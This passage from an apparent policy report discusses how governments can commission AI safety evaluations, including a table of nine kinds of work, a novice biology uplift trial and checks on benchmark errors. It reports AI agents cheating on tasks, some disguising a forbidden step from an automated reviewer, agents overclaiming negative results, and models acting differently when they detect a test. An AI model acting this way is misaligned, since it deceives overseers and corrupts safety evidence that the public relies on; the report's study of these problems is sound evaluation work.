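The agents' main fault was treating a few weak experiments that found nothing as evidence that there was nothing to find. This would be dangerous in a testing institute, where an agent checking whether a model helps with biological weapons could report that it was harmless after too little testing. For now, agents are better suited to building test environments, trying thousands of jailbreaks and sorting transcripts, while people decide what to test and whether a negative result means anything.

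The reduction in staff from using agents depends on how long it takes to check their work. If agents did 60 percent of the work and staff needed a quarter of the time saved to check it, the government would need 55 percent of the original staff, or about 18 to 183 people for ten models a year. The remaining staff would need more expertise on average, because the agents would do much of the routine work.

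The checking has to be thorough. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. A government that used a company's agents to test the same company's models would have this problem too, and would depend on the company for both the model and much of the labor to test it. It could instead run open-weight models on its own computers, but those agents would be less capable.

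## Which evaluations and safety research are worth commissioning

No government institute can test every new model thoroughly, even if AI agents do much of the routine work, so officials have to choose which work is worth paying for and who should do it. Thurnherr and colleagues set out a procedure for choosing who should develop an evaluation, and much of it also applies to other safety research.

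### Who can do the work, and who should

When Thurnherr and colleagues published the procedure in January 2025, they announced nine criteria in the abstract but numbered only eight in the text. Four concern the risk and four the testing method:

- Risk: subject expertise, such as virology; the need for secret information; urgency; and how strong a reason the test's developer has to prevent the harm.
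- Method: access to the model; the cost of development; technical skill, such as knowing how to prompt a model; and how easily a government can verify that the finished test works.

Officials first ask who could develop the test. A university team without security clearances can't use classified data, and a small non-profit may not have the money. It is also easy to underestimate how much access a team needs. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, criminals will be able to train the model further, so the people who design the test must be able to do the same. Thurnherr and colleagues add that it may be wise to test some closed models this way, because their weights could leak.

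Officials then choose among the remaining candidates by asking who would produce an effective test fastest and who is independent enough given the seriousness of the harm. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, officials also ask whether, and how soon, they would notice that its test didn't work. Speed matters more than the other criteria when the harm could come soon and no adequate test exists.

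The most sensitive of Thurnherr and colleagues' three examples is a test of whether a model would give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Evaluators may need classified data and almost complete access to the model, so a government institute should build this test itself. The nuclear tests at the American weapons laboratories required similar secrecy.

An uplift study that uses only unclassified biology doesn't require security clearances, but it needs specialists, who are scarce. A model could also help an attacker in many uncertain ways. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore suggest that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that officials can verify. They give the same advice for black-box hacking tests, because most of the information is unclassified and both government and outside groups have cybersecurity experts.

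Both examples now look harder than they did. Thurnherr and colleagues assumed that an uplift study would be fairly cheap because it needs no long technical development. But METR (2026) reports that a laboratory trial in 2025 cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so few small organisations could run one without a large grant. The accidents in Irregular's test environment showed that hacking tests also require someone who can keep a model contained, which none of the eight criteria covers.

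### Nine kinds of work

The procedure assumes that someone has already decided to develop a particular evaluation. A government with a limited budget should first ask which decision the result would inform, and whether companies would do enough of the work anyway. For nine kinds of work, reasonable answers are:

| Work | Decision it informs | Why companies do too little | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
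| Uplift studies | Whether a model needs stronger safeguards | The studies take longer than a release schedule allows | Grants to several outside teams |
| Held-out test sets | Whether a new model needs closer study | A company's own secret test doesn't convince outsiders | Specialists write the questions; the government owns them |
| Cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking tests) | When to warn banks and power companies | Competitors would share the benefit | Contractors build them; government staff control their use |
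| Safeguard red-teaming | Whether safeguards are ready for release | Success delays the company's own product | Government staff, with outsiders paid partly by results |
| Tests of whether models behave differently when they detect a test | How far to trust other tests | A bad result weakens the company's own safety evidence | Grants for methods; government staff apply them |
| Human baselines | What a score means | Every competitor can use the result | An ordinary contract |
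| Replication of company claims | Whether to rely on a company's risk report | The company gains little if someone finds an error | Government staff, or a contractor with no ties to the company |
| Incident investigation | Which rules and precautions to change | The findings may be embarrassing or lead to lawsuits | A permanent government team with specialists on call |
| Basic alignment and interpretability research | What developers could do to make future models safe | The benefits come late and go partly to competitors | Grants for several different approaches |

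Human baselines are probably the best value for a government with little money, because they make existing scores easier to interpret. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about fixing problems in experiments. The latest models score between 55 and 61 percent on it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Leading human experts averaged only 22 percent on the portions they took, so the models' scores are better than they look. Novices with help from AI models scored 28 percent, also well below the newest models working alone.

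A ministry can specify a baseline fairly precisely. The contract can cover all the main choices that the AI Security Institute lists: how expert the participants should be, whether they can use the internet, how long they have, what reward they get for doing well, and how to check that they are paying attention.

The government should own held-out test sets, even when a company such as Scale helps to write them. METR puts the cost of the virology test at about $400,000 and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. But models seem to overtake experts on most such benchmarks within months, after which the benchmark no longer helps to rule out a risk. A contract for a test set should therefore include replacements.

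A cyber range can stay useful for longer, because contractors can add defences and new targets as models improve. If the government pays for one and lets several evaluators use it, they don't each have to build their own. But a fault in a shared range affects everyone who uses it, as happened with Irregular's test environment. Government staff should therefore control its use.

A red-teaming report on safeguards is hardest to judge when it lists no weaknesses. A bonus for each new weakness they find gives outside teams a reason to keep looking. Officials could also include a model in which they have planted a weakness, to see whether the team finds it. The government's own staff should still handle attacks that involve classified information.

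Tests of whether models behave differently when they detect a test are valuable because they affect how far officials can trust every other result. An evaluator can give a model the same task in two forms, one that is obviously a test and one that resembles ordinary work, and compare how often it misbehaves. The model may still recognise the second form as a test. Records of its behaviour with real customers would be a better comparison, but the developer holds them. Academics can work on the methods with open-weight models, but someone then has to apply them inside the companies. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access for outside evaluators, which would also let officials see the terms of the contracts.

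Replicating a company's claims is cheaper than designing a new test, since the company has already chosen the tasks and the method. Officials can pick the few results that matter most to the company's case for release and repeat those tests on the same version of the model. Replication would not reveal tests the company ran but left out of its report. Thurnherr and colleagues mention a remedy, requiring developers to register their safety tests before running them.

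Incident investigations can't wait for a tender like the European Commission's, which took about six months. A government needs a small permanent team, specialists who have already signed contracts, and a legal right to see the company's records. If the government lacks that right, the company can decide what investigators see, as OpenAI did when it set the period that METR's team could examine.

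Officials are least able to judge quality in basic alignment research, so it makes sense to fund several teams with different ideas, as Britain's Alignment Project has done. Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained network, is easier to score. Testers can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether a method finds it, much as IARPA did with trojans.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

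Uplift studies are among the most expensive evaluations to commission, and their results are easy to misread. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one study in which 57 novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with help from AI models. It was unclear whether such help would be as useful in a laboratory, where people also need practical skill. The earlier laboratory studies it lists had only eight or ten participants.

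*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models.

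Participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless material. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

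Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant. The group with AI models did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

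These results don't show that the models were useless. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. For a one-sided test that would detect such a difference 90 percent of the time, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = [1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.28√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI models, and p̄ is their average. The researchers chose the trial's size by putting their expected rates into this formula, which gives 75 people per group. But the tasks were much harder than they had expected. If AI models had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting this increase. Detecting it reliably would take about 440 people per group, by the same formula.

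After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between. A minister who read only that the trial had found "no significant difference" could easily mistake that for proof that the models were safe.

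### What the trial cost and who paid

The trial cost $1.9 million for 153 participants, or about $12,400 each. If costs rose in proportion, a trial with 880 people would cost about $11 million, more than the American testing centre's annual budget. METR describes most of the costs as fixed, so the real figure would probably be lower. One of the trial's senior authors, who wrote METR's account, thinks a shortage of good staff, particularly people who can organise such studies, is a bigger obstacle than money.

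The Frontier Model Forum (the AI companies' industry body), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Employees of six large technology companies also helped design or run the trial. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, so there is no particular reason to suspect bias. But a government that plans to base a costly rule on such a trial should pay for the trial through a public or pooled fund, and keep AI companies off any board that can block publication.

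The arrangement that Thurnherr and colleagues recommend for uplift studies fits this trial well, except that they thought such studies would not need extensive access to models. Active Site's participants used models with their safety classifiers switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, so a government may have to negotiate that access for the researchers.

### Old models and new decisions

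Most of the AI models in the trial date from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Companies launched four new leading models during the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were much worse at handling poorly written questions. The trial is therefore a useful baseline, but it is weak evidence of how much help a novice could get now.

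The result still influenced how people judged the danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and successful forecasters to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with AI models would succeed, about five times the true figure. When 65 of them answered again after learning the result, their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

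Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk if a later trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI models and 5 percent without them. The median estimate rose to 0.7 percent. By the formula above, a trial would need only about 53 people per group to detect a difference that large. A repeat of the 2025 trial at the same size would therefore be able to detect a large improvement in how much models help novices, but it would probably miss a modest one.

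Before paying for a repeat, a government should write down what it would do in response to each possible result. For instance, it might require stronger safeguards if the success rate reached a certain level and change nothing otherwise. If officials would do the same thing whatever the result, they could spend the $1.9 million better elsewhere.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This schedule works for models that stay on a company's own servers, because the company can tighten their safeguards later, but not for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. For those, the trial has to come before the release, or officials must rely on results from a similar model.

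Companies' own trials tend to be quicker and less informative. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI developer Reflection tested whether an early version gave novices more help with planning a biological weapon than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial covered one pathogen, involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result. Comparing a new model with one that people can already use is a sensible way to estimate added risk, and a public trial could make the same comparison with more participants.

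Britain will soon have another body that could organise such work. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the government's description of its new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more in computing, model credits, access and technical support. The lab's first projects will aim to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments. If it later ran uplift trials on the two companies' models, it would have a conflict of interest because it relies on them for so much of its support.

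### Checking what arrives

A ministry that buys a test set should expect mistakes in it. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark* describes an assessment of 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, which found large differences in quality. Most were strongest in design and weakest in implementation, so a convincing proposal does little to guarantee a good test set.

Even widely used benchmarks can contain serious errors. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. It reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 percent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The share across all 500 may be lower, but it is at least 16 percent. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of them. If a test of a dangerous ability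 rejects correct answers, a model will look safer than it is.

Officials can find errors on this scale cheaply by having experts check a random sample. If a share *f* of the questions is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty question among *n* is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 42 percent of the questions faulty, a sample of 10 would include at least one faulty question more than 99 percent of the time. With 5 percent faulty, a sample of 59 would include at least one 95 percent of the time. Having two experts each spend an hour on every question in the larger sample, at $150 an hour, would cost about $18,000, less than 5 percent of what the virology test cost to develop. The experts should also check the questions that every model gets wrong, since many of those are likely to be faulty.

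The ministry should also repeat some of the contractor's test runs on the same version of the model, and have a person re-mark some of the answers. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document available from Singapore's AI safety institute, can help with part of this. It covers automated evaluations with multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but not how evaluators should build their own tests, so a ministry that commissions a new test needs its own standards for how it is built.

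Officials can also check a contractor's test by having someone else write 50 questions of similar difficulty and keeping them secret from the contractor. If a model does much better on the contractor's questions than on the secret ones, the contractor's questions may have leaked into the model's training data, or they may be easier. Small gaps mean little with so few questions, because a model with a true accuracy of about 60 percent on both sets could easily score 10 points higher on one by chance.

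For a large study, the best check is a second team with access to the original records, as the novice trial shows. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right DNA pieces before assembling them. According to Hong and colleagues' data, 56 people in the group with AI models had requested the correct pieces, and 12 people in the group finished the task. That made it look as if most had failed for lack of practical skill.

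Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that many of these people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 out of 29), compared with 21 percent (12 out of 56) on the original figures. Bad advice from the models explained more of the failures than it had first seemed to, and better models could remove that obstacle.

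The second team was not completely independent, because Jon Sanders, a co-author of the reanalysis, had also helped with the original trial. A government could hire a team with no such connection, but that team would still need the notebooks and the conversations with the models. The contract for the original study should require the researchers to keep these records and hand them over, with participants' names removed, before the government makes the final payment.
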